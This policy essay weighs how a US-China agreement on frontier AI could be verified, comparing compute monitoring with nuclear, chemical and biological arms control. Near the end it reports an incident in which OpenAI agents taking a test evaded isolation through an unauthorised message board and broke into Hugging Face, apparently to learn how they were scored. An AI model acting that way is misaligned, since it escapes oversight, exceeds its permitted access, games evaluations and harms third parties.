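Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell whether those chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, warns that a state that controls a data centre could make these uses hard to tell apart. Slowing the connections between chips might block large training runs while allowing ordinary use, but Scher and Thiergart see many drawbacks.

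Another approach is to check the training itself. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data it used in between. Inspectors choose some of the intervals at random, repeat that part of the training on computers that both countries trust, and check whether they get the same result. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, repeating 60 of them would give the inspectors about a 95% chance of choosing at least one that was falsified. Ansari rates this method as still needing research, because nobody has yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

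Inspectors who repeat declared work also have to show that it accounts for all the computing at the site, since the chips could have done other work too. Electricity use is one way to estimate the total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that power readings alone leave some uncertainty, which inspectors can reduce by re-running declared work on their own hardware.

A small margin can hide a lot of computing at a big site. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. One hidden run of that size would then use less than half a percent of the site's monthly capacity. IAEA inspectors have the same problem at large plutonium plants.

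Baker and colleagues describe three technical sources of evidence: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. They outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect states could get round all three sources until engineers make substantial progress.

### When the records do not fit

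Suppose a Chinese data centre uses more electricity than its declared work explains. The secretariat would ask the operator why and, if the answer was unconvincing, request managed access. Inspectors might then compare serial numbers with the inventory, check that nobody had opened the sensors, and repeat some of the declared work. China could cover unrelated equipment, as a host can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that sensitive sites could have more automated checks and let foreign inspectors into less of the building.

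False alarms would probably be common. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, when nobody was trying to fool it. If such software screened 1,000 jobs, 10 of them large training runs, and was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 harmless jobs. About five in six alerts would be false, and each could lead to a request for access.

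The secretariat would also have to work fast. If owners reported every three months, a developer who began a 100-day run just after one report would have finished about nine-tenths of it by the next. Daley writes that discovering a run after the developer has trained and copied the model gives a government "information, not a warning". He therefore wants continuous reporting during training, rapid inspections, and penalties agreed in advance, such as closer monitoring or the loss of market access.

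### What is ready and what is not

| Step | Available now | Still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Trade data and estimates of who owns the chips | A registry of individual chips, with checks on their location |
| Finding data centres | Satellites, electricity records and intelligence | Reliable detection of small or hidden sites |
| Usage records | Cloud companies' billing and power data | Secure meters inside chips, and proof of how a developer trained a model |
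| Comparison | Software that recognises training when owners cooperate | Software that hostile owners cannot fool, and computers that both countries trust |
| Managed access | Physical inspections | Inspection methods that reliably protect models and data |

Ansari sorts 20 such mechanisms by readiness and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. Checking a chip's location is among the easier ones. Servers at known locations send the chip a signal and time its reply. Because the reply can't travel faster than light, the delay gives a maximum distance between the chip and each server. One estimate puts the cost of such a network at under $1 million over several years.

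Secure meters that count a chip's operations are much further off. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop them, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that now takes 29,000 H100s to train would take about 70 after five and a half years, and four or five after eight. The trend is not reliable over that long a period, but even a twofold yearly improvement would reduce the number to about 640 after five and a half years. The meters would then be useful for monitoring the most advanced models of their time, but would arrive too late to contain models at today's frontier.

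### What a count of training compute misses

Efficiency gains are one of several reasons training compute could stop being a good guide to danger. Developers may also spread training over many places. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. These models are small compared with frontier models, but the United States and China would need a rule for adding up the compute used in a run divided between companies or countries.

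Reasoning models often do better when they have more compute to work through a problem, and Daley notes that this can produce new capabilities without a new training run.

Finally, somebody who steals a model or downloads an openly released one doesn't need to train anything. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the openly released model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. An agreement on training might have given governments notice of such a model, but it wouldn't stop people from using it afterwards. Daley accepts that training compute is only a warning sign and that governments would have to change what they monitor as AI changes.

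### Whether solving one problem worsens another

Daley's central claim is that the problems of verification make one another worse. A government fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it shares less, and its rival becomes less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this doubt to demand closer monitoring, which makes the first government more fearful. AI speeds up this cycle because software that can spot a hidden training run in chip records may also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. A government also has to consider what future software might find in the records it hands over today.

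The false alarms in the earlier example fit this account, since better detection software would lead to more requests for access. Continuous reporting fits it too, since it would give earlier warning but reveal more about a laboratory's schedule. The effect is strongest when the threshold has to fall. After three years of threefold annual improvement, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²⁴, less than GPT-4 used. Monitoring would then extend to many smaller companies and perhaps universities, all with secrets of their own. Epoch AI warns that at levels well below the frontier, the number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

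Whether the cycle escalates depends on how strongly each government reacts. If a country releases ten new kinds of data and, out of caution, withdraws five others, its rival still learns more than before, and the two can reach a settlement. If it withdraws twelve, the rival knows less after each round. Daley does not estimate how strong the reaction would be.

In nuclear arms control, engineers and negotiators sometimes limited how much inspections revealed, as with the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk and the soft covers over warheads under New START. Baker argued in a 2023 study that, with enough preparation, worries about secrecy and cost in checking AI agreements would be no worse than those governments had already managed with nuclear weapons.

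That preparation includes a secure way to inspect AI chips without exposing what is on them, which engineers have not yet perfected. This is harder than covering warheads at a missile base, where inspectors only needed to count them. Inspectors at a data centre need to know something about what the chips computed, which may be the owner's most valuable secret.

A cruder option, noted in *The Closing Window* (2026), is for states that do not trust chip monitoring to switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Inspectors would learn few secrets from an idle data centre, but it would also earn nothing. That might be acceptable under a strict halt, but it would make little sense under Daley's agreement, which is supposed to let development continue.

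Daley's claim is therefore most convincing for a treaty meant to prevent anyone from reaching a fixed level of ability. An agreement that only gives warning of the largest runs would be less affected, because those runs are fewer and easier to detect.

Daley expects only to slow the cycle, not to break it. He wants the inspected country to be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but not in a whole system facing a hostile state. He also wants experts to try to defeat the monitoring under agreed conditions, and to publish how much doubt remains while keeping the methods secret. Politicians would still have to decide how much doubt to accept, as they did in the 1963 dispute over nuclear test inspections. But they would find it harder to invent technical objections.

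The 1996 nuclear test ban is a precedent for starting technical work before the politics are settled. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the treaty's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for that timetable and suggests short rounds of testing, which might at first be unofficial or held in each country separately. Panda also recommends doing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts.

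## Where the comparisons hold and where they fail

Frontier AI resembles each of the earlier cases in some way, but people want it far more than they wanted most of the others. The table compares all five on factors that affect whether restraint can work.

| | Human cloning | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | Very low | Low in most armed forces; the Soviet Union was an exception | Moderate, and falling by the 1990s | High in a few states, low in most | Very high among companies, governments and the public |
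| **Developers** | A few laboratories | Governments | Governments, with ingredients from industry | Governments, nine of which have the bomb | A few private companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| **Ease of copying** | Hard: every clone needs an egg and a pregnancy | Easy for anyone who has the germ | Moderate: the recipes are known, but an army needs tonnes | Hard: every bomb needs kilograms of rare material | Hard to train a model, easy to copy a finished one |
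| **Separation of civilian from harmful use** | Clear once an embryo is in a womb | Poor | Partial, with the help of lists | Partial, with the help of inspections | Poor |
| **Measurable quantity to limit** | None needed | None that works well | Tonnes of listed chemicals | Kilograms of material, missiles, warheads | Chips and training compute, which only roughly indicate danger |
| **What a cheater gains** | Very little | A weapon that is hard to control | A weapon for battle or terror | Protection from attack | Possibly a decisive lead, possibly a disaster |
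| **Agreement about the danger** | Broad on the risk to the child, none on embryos | Broad | Broad | Broad | Weak |

Inspectors could track chips as they track uranium, but a finished model, like a germ, is easy to reproduce. Nuclear methods are therefore more useful for controlling how developers make a model than for controlling its spread afterwards.

### Vaynman and Volpe's two variables

Coe and Vaynman showed that inspections can fail because they expose too much. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this problem worst. Nearly all technology is dual use, so dual use alone cannot explain why states managed to limit long-range missiles but not cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe propose two other variables to explain the difference.

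One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military and civilian versions develop along the same path, how their owners deploy them and how quickly one can be converted into the other. A battleship has armour and heavy guns that a cargo ship lacks, while many military drones look like civilian ones. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely.

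The other is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors at a uranium plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors at a drone factory might learn about many other drones, including some that the treaty doesn't cover.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
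| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology: close inspections, which states can tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953: the "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. Five of those cases were in the dead zone, where states need close inspections but cannot safely allow them. The only agreement on any of the five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

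Vaynman and Volpe's best evidence comes from technologies that changed category. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on SALT I. Better satellites helped, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart.

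Anti-satellite weapons became harder to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks on these weapons failed. The last began in 1987, the year the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors under the INF Treaty, so hostility between them cannot fully explain the failures.

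The theory fits nuclear weapons well. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but did not think inspections would expose the rest of their defences. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that they had no bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe's distinction between chemistry and biology is less convincing. They describe both as providing weapons for a few specialised military units and having civilian uses throughout the economy, yet they put chemical technology among the niche cases and modern biotechnology in the dead zone. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that inspections may be possible even with a large civilian industry, if the military side is small and the industry helps to design them.

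Vaynman and Volpe do not cover cloning because it is not a weapon, but by their measures it would belong with nuclear technology. Research and reproductive cloning look the same until someone implants an embryo, but inspectors in a cloning laboratory would learn few military or economic secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone. Any sign that a system has a military purpose would be buried in its code, so inspectors would need to see how the system works. Because AI will be part of so many weapons and products, that access could reveal a great deal about all of them. They predict that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

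That prediction is mainly about military uses of AI. A cap on training runs would apply to civilian and military models alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. They would only have to distinguish large training runs from other computing, which is feasible for the biggest runs but becomes harder as training grows more efficient. A training cap would therefore resemble limits on warships more than limits on cyber weapons, at least for a while. The second problem would remain, because the same data centres may serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies.

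The theory also has little evidence on technologies like AI. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors because states have little reason to limit them. AI is in some ways more like a component than a weapon, but some governments may have a reason to limit it.

### Critics and defenders of the nuclear analogy

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that nuclear weapons and AI have a lot in common, including catastrophic risks, arms races and a dependence on scarce physical inputs. They think the differences matter more. AI is general-purpose, private companies lead its development, it is getting much cheaper, and anyone can download many of the models. They want governments to borrow from agreements on cyberspace, outer space and biology as well as nuclear weapons.

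Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison useful as a warning about power held by one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. The comparison is weaker on how the harm happens, because a nuclear strike kills directly while a released model does harm later, when people misuse it. Gibbons also thinks nuclear language is misleading policymakers. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and a few months later the American energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Officials who think of AI this way may conclude that their job is to build advanced AI first.

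Defenders of the analogy mostly agree that the technologies differ. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use nuclear history because it is the longest record of hostile great powers building checks that both sides could trust. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, values it for its lessons about behaviour, which do not depend on the technology. Scientists warned governments about nuclear weapons, the NPT helped to make the bomb shameful, and the superpowers reduced risks through matching steps.

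McNamara cites a Cold War idea called GRIT (Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction). One side makes a small concession, announces it and invites the other to respond, and each response leads to a slightly larger step. In June 1963 Kennedy promised that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and a treaty followed within two months. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons shows the risk of this approach, because the Soviet Union responded by signing a treaty banning them while running a secret weapons programme. A first step is safest when the country taking it would lose little if the other side cheated, as was true of Nixon's.

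Critics and defenders of the comparisons both have a good case, because they are mostly discussing different parts of the history. Governments cannot apply the rules for uranium to software, but rivals who distrust each other face similar problems whatever they are limiting.

### AI is general-purpose

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls policy based on the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed, especially because AI is a general-purpose technology. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, adds that arms control works by counting and capping a class of weapons, whereas countries compete in AI over chips, factories, talent and energy.

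Klyman and Piliero explain that a model that helps chemists find medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They say a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, but no comparable step separates harmless AI from harmful AI.

The comparisons draw too sharp a line between civilian and military nuclear technology. Some countries extract plutonium for reactor fuel, but it can also be used in weapons. Vaynman and Volpe class civilian and military nuclear technology as hard to tell apart for similar reasons. IAEA inspectors work around this by measuring nuclear material.

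Chemistry, like AI, is general-purpose, but the Chemical Weapons Convention concentrates its checks on listed chemicals. An AI agreement could likewise cover a few very large training runs and exempt everything else.

This reply shows that a limit on general-purpose technology can be written, but not that companies would accept it. Chemical manufacturers gave up almost nothing they wanted to sell. AI companies would have to give up or delay their next and most valuable product, because the abilities that make a model dangerous often also make it useful. AI's generality therefore makes limits harder for companies to accept more than it makes them harder for negotiators to define.

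Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what states do with AI, and Vaynman and Volpe suggest the same for anything in the dead zone. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the tools. A 1972 agreement restrained dangerous manoeuvres between American and Soviet warships without limiting the ships. Such rules stay relevant as technology changes, but governments can respond only after someone breaks them. Responding afterwards may be tolerable for online propaganda, but it would be useless against an AI system that nobody could stop.

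### Private companies lead

According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons and still guard them closely. McNamara points out that the American government has less control over AI developers and hesitates to regulate them strictly because it wants the military benefits of their lead.

However, treaties regularly reach private companies, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does through inspections of chemical plants. Klyman and Piliero themselves cite the Outer Space Treaty, which holds countries responsible for what their companies do in space. It also helps that only a few companies can train the largest models, far fewer than the chemical plants that inspectors already visit.

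The companies' attitude may matter more than their legal status. Chemical manufacturers supported inspections and drug manufacturers resisted them, and the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors while the biological weapons treaty has none. AI developers have sent mixed signals. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower progress at the frontier. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, suspects that the voluntary accord they then signed could give loss-making laboratories a convenient excuse to spend less. That motive could help a treaty, since companies keep promises more reliably when doing so also suits their finances. But Mahmood also describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, with investors and rivals pressing each of them to keep going.

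### Software copies freely

Nuclear smugglers have to move fuel, equipment or people, any of which intelligence agencies may notice, whereas AI models are just files. "All it takes is one person to leak the model," Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told CyberScoop in 2023 (*Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*). Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further, and that models one generation behind the best are often free to download.

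Nuclear agreements also do little to stop the spread of knowledge. The basic principles of a bomb have been public for decades, and safeguards work by controlling nuclear material. AI agreements could similarly focus on chips and training, before there is a model file to copy.

Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes that American cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share software and models, host foreign open models only if they have passed safety tests. China might adopt a similar system. This would keep untested models from most ordinary users, but people who already had the files could still share them privately.

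How much copying matters depends on what the agreement is for. If it is meant to stop terrorists from getting a model that can help them design a virus, one leak may defeat it. If it is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, the hard part is preventing the first one, and leaks of weaker models matter mainly because they help other developers catch up.

Copying can also help. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, because each country was safer if the other's weapons were secure. A good method for controlling AI would be even easier to share, but developers would first have to find one and be sure that it would not also make a rival's models more capable.

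### There is no agreed danger line

Robert Trager, a political scientist, told CyberScoop that nobody knows exactly what rules AI will need because nobody knows exactly what it will do. Fujimoto and Benz raise a related problem about measurement. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell the banned SS-20 missile from a permitted missile that looked the same from outside. Experts on both sides could check the reading against an objective standard. No instrument can detect a dangerous AI model before it does harm. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

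But few of the thresholds in earlier treaties marked the point at which danger began. A missile with a range of 5,501 kilometres is no safer than one with a range of 5,499, and someone might be able to build a bomb with slightly less than 8 kg of plutonium. Negotiators needed numbers that both sides could measure, and an AI agreement could use training compute as such a number. Training keeps getting more efficient, so an AI treaty would also need an agreed method for changing its threshold.

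Governments also disagree about how serious the danger is, and no measurement can settle that disagreement. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do to a city. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's research centre CISAC, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking. It suggests nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, as a better comparison. Scientists know nuclear winter only from models and disagree about how severe it would be. Governments can still take precautions against such a danger, but they are likely to sacrifice less to prevent it than they would for a danger they had seen.

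### Progress outruns diplomacy

McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China under Biden, wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, before the presidents' May 2026 summit, that AI models were doubling in capability every four months. He does not explain how he measures capability. At that rate, models would become about 180 times as capable during negotiations as long as the SALT I talks, which took two and a half years. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, concludes that traditional treaties may be too slow and that oversight has to work at "software speed".

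Diplomats sometimes work fast. They finished the 1963 test ban in 12 days, though they had been discussing nuclear tests for five years. A treaty can also let officials update technical rules without renegotiating it, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did when they added the Novichok nerve agents. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on AI. They recommend confidence-building measures that governments can begin sooner, such as sharing information about military AI research.

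Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risks at Longview Philanthropy, told CyberScoop that nuclear controls "started off really weak and have gotten better over time". That is true, but the improvement was slow. The IAEA didn't get its model Additional Protocol until it was 40 years old. The delay was tolerable because Iraq had not finished a bomb. If AI improves as fast as McGuire says, governments may not have time to learn from a similar failure. A small early agreement that slowed development would be especially valuable, because it would give diplomats time to negotiate a better one.

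### Whether the leader will bargain

The hardest objection to answer is that a lead in AI might be decisive. Trager told CyberScoop that major powers have never agreed to limit a technology they considered vital to their security unless they had a military substitute for it. The earlier cases fit this rule fairly well. Nixon could give up biological weapons because the United States had nuclear weapons, and both superpowers could stop testing in the atmosphere because they could test underground. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, it would have no obvious substitute.

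Mahmood adds that the superpowers made their strategic arms agreements either at rough parity or after one country decided that it could not win. The United States is ahead of China in AI, but not by a comfortable margin:

- McGuire put China eight months behind in the spring of 2026.
- Mahmood cited estimates of six to twelve months in November.
- Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives a lag of several months or more.

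The American lead in hardware is much larger. McGuire expected China to produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and Mahmood gives about 4%. China has more compute than it produces because its companies also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that democracies had a substantial lead in compute but that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" in model intelligence.

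McGuire wants the United States to widen its lead before it negotiates. He argues that China will not accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up. At the only official AI dialogue under Biden, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire believes that closing the loopholes in those controls could increase the American lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then see American AI as a grave threat and would welcome even modest limits on it. China would also be more likely to comply, for fear that the United States would use its superior AI to catch it cheating.

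By McGuire's doubling rate, an eight-month lead means models four times as capable as China's. An 18-month lead would make them about 23 times as capable, and a 24-month lead 64 times. China might want a deal at that point.

It is harder to see why the United States would sign. A lead large enough to frighten China into signing might also persuade American leaders that they could win outright. The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent, because the United States then had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and Stalin responded by building a bomb. McGuire could reply that the Soviet Union expected to catch up, whereas China would not. But if China could not catch up, the United States would have even less reason to give up its lead.

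Widening the lead would also take time. If Chinese progress stopped, the lead would grow by one month each month, so it would take 10 months to reach 18 months and 16 months to reach 24. If China continued at half the American speed, those times would double, to 20 and 32 months. American companies would have to keep advancing throughout, which is a serious drawback if the danger is close. Export controls might not be enough. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

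In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) agree that the United States needs leverage but would use it differently. They argue that China will not sign anything that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI development to win a deal that slows both countries. The threat has to be believable, and China has to trust that the United States will drop it once there is a deal.

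Others would start talking without waiting for more leverage. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued before the September 2026 talks that nobody should expect a treaty but it would be foolish not to discuss loss of control and a slower pace. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that the two countries extend their understanding about human control of nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse. McGuire had doubted that the two countries would give up AI's advantages in any military field except nuclear weapons. The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced in November would count against that view if the governments put it in writing and kept to it.

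American hawks disagree about what China wants. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) believes that China strongly prefers international arms control for AI, while McGuire describes it as extremely sceptical of arms control. Both could be right if China wants talks, or limits on the United States, but not limits on itself. The Chinese view of history gives little encouragement. A columnist in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* mentioned the superpowers' nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing and was told, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." China also has its own reasons to be cautious about AI, and Mahmood notes that its top spy chief has called the technology a serious threat to Communist Party rule.

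The best answer to the whole objection is the idea behind the trust dilemma, that a country gains little by winning if it cannot control what it has built. If both governments believed this, existing AI, which both could keep, would be an acceptable substitute. Neither government currently acts as if it does.

### Whether an agreement needs a shock

McGuire argues that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis frightened them, and that Chinese leaders have had no such experience. This slightly overstates the case, since the superpowers stopped nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, though without a treaty. Klyman and Piliero likewise trace nuclear controls to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher then on OpenAI's board, summed up what people who want controls on AI now are asking: "Do we have to wait? Can we not skip that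 step?"

| Event | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Japan, August 1945 | The Baruch Plan, which failed | 10 months to the proposal |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | The hotline and a partial test ban | 8 to 10 months |
| India's nuclear test, May 1974 | First meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group | 18 months |
| Discovery of Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | The IAEA's model Additional Protocol | 6 years |
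| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Announcement of a US-China incident channel | About 2 months |

In the most recent of these events, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

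The break-in changed the debate. Mahmood lists the break-in, attempts to use Anthropic's Claude for bioweapons research, and growing public anxiety among the reasons company leaders called for a slowdown. By mid-September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But the incident channel was only partly a response to the break-in, since the Center for American Progress describes the September dialogue as a follow-up to the May summit, which took place two months before the attack.

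The break-in at Hugging Face was a far weaker shock than the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy and Khrushchev both had reason to fear that their countries would be destroyed within days. The break-in killed nobody, and Chinese leaders could regard it as an American company's failure. It was more like the sheep deaths in Utah in 1968, which contributed to Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons because his advisers already had good reasons to do so. No American or Chinese leader has yet found equally good reasons to give up a lead in AI.

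The restrictions on human cloning show that governments can also act without a disaster, although they gave up little by doing so. Even a terrible shock does not guarantee restraint. Hiroshima led the United States to propose international control of atomic energy, but it also led Stalin to begin a crash programme to build a bomb. A frightening demonstration of AI could have both effects too, especially if it looked more like a weapon than an accident.

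Shocks have done the most to produce arms control agreements when diplomats already had a proposal ready. The idea of a test ban limited to the atmosphere was several years old by the time of the Cuban missile crisis. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an initiative to have governments, companies and security experts shape AI together before today's choices limit their options. If they prepare workable limits in advance, a minor incident might be enough to get those limits adopted. Otherwise, governments may respond to the next break-in as they did to the last one, by setting up a channel for reporting such incidents.
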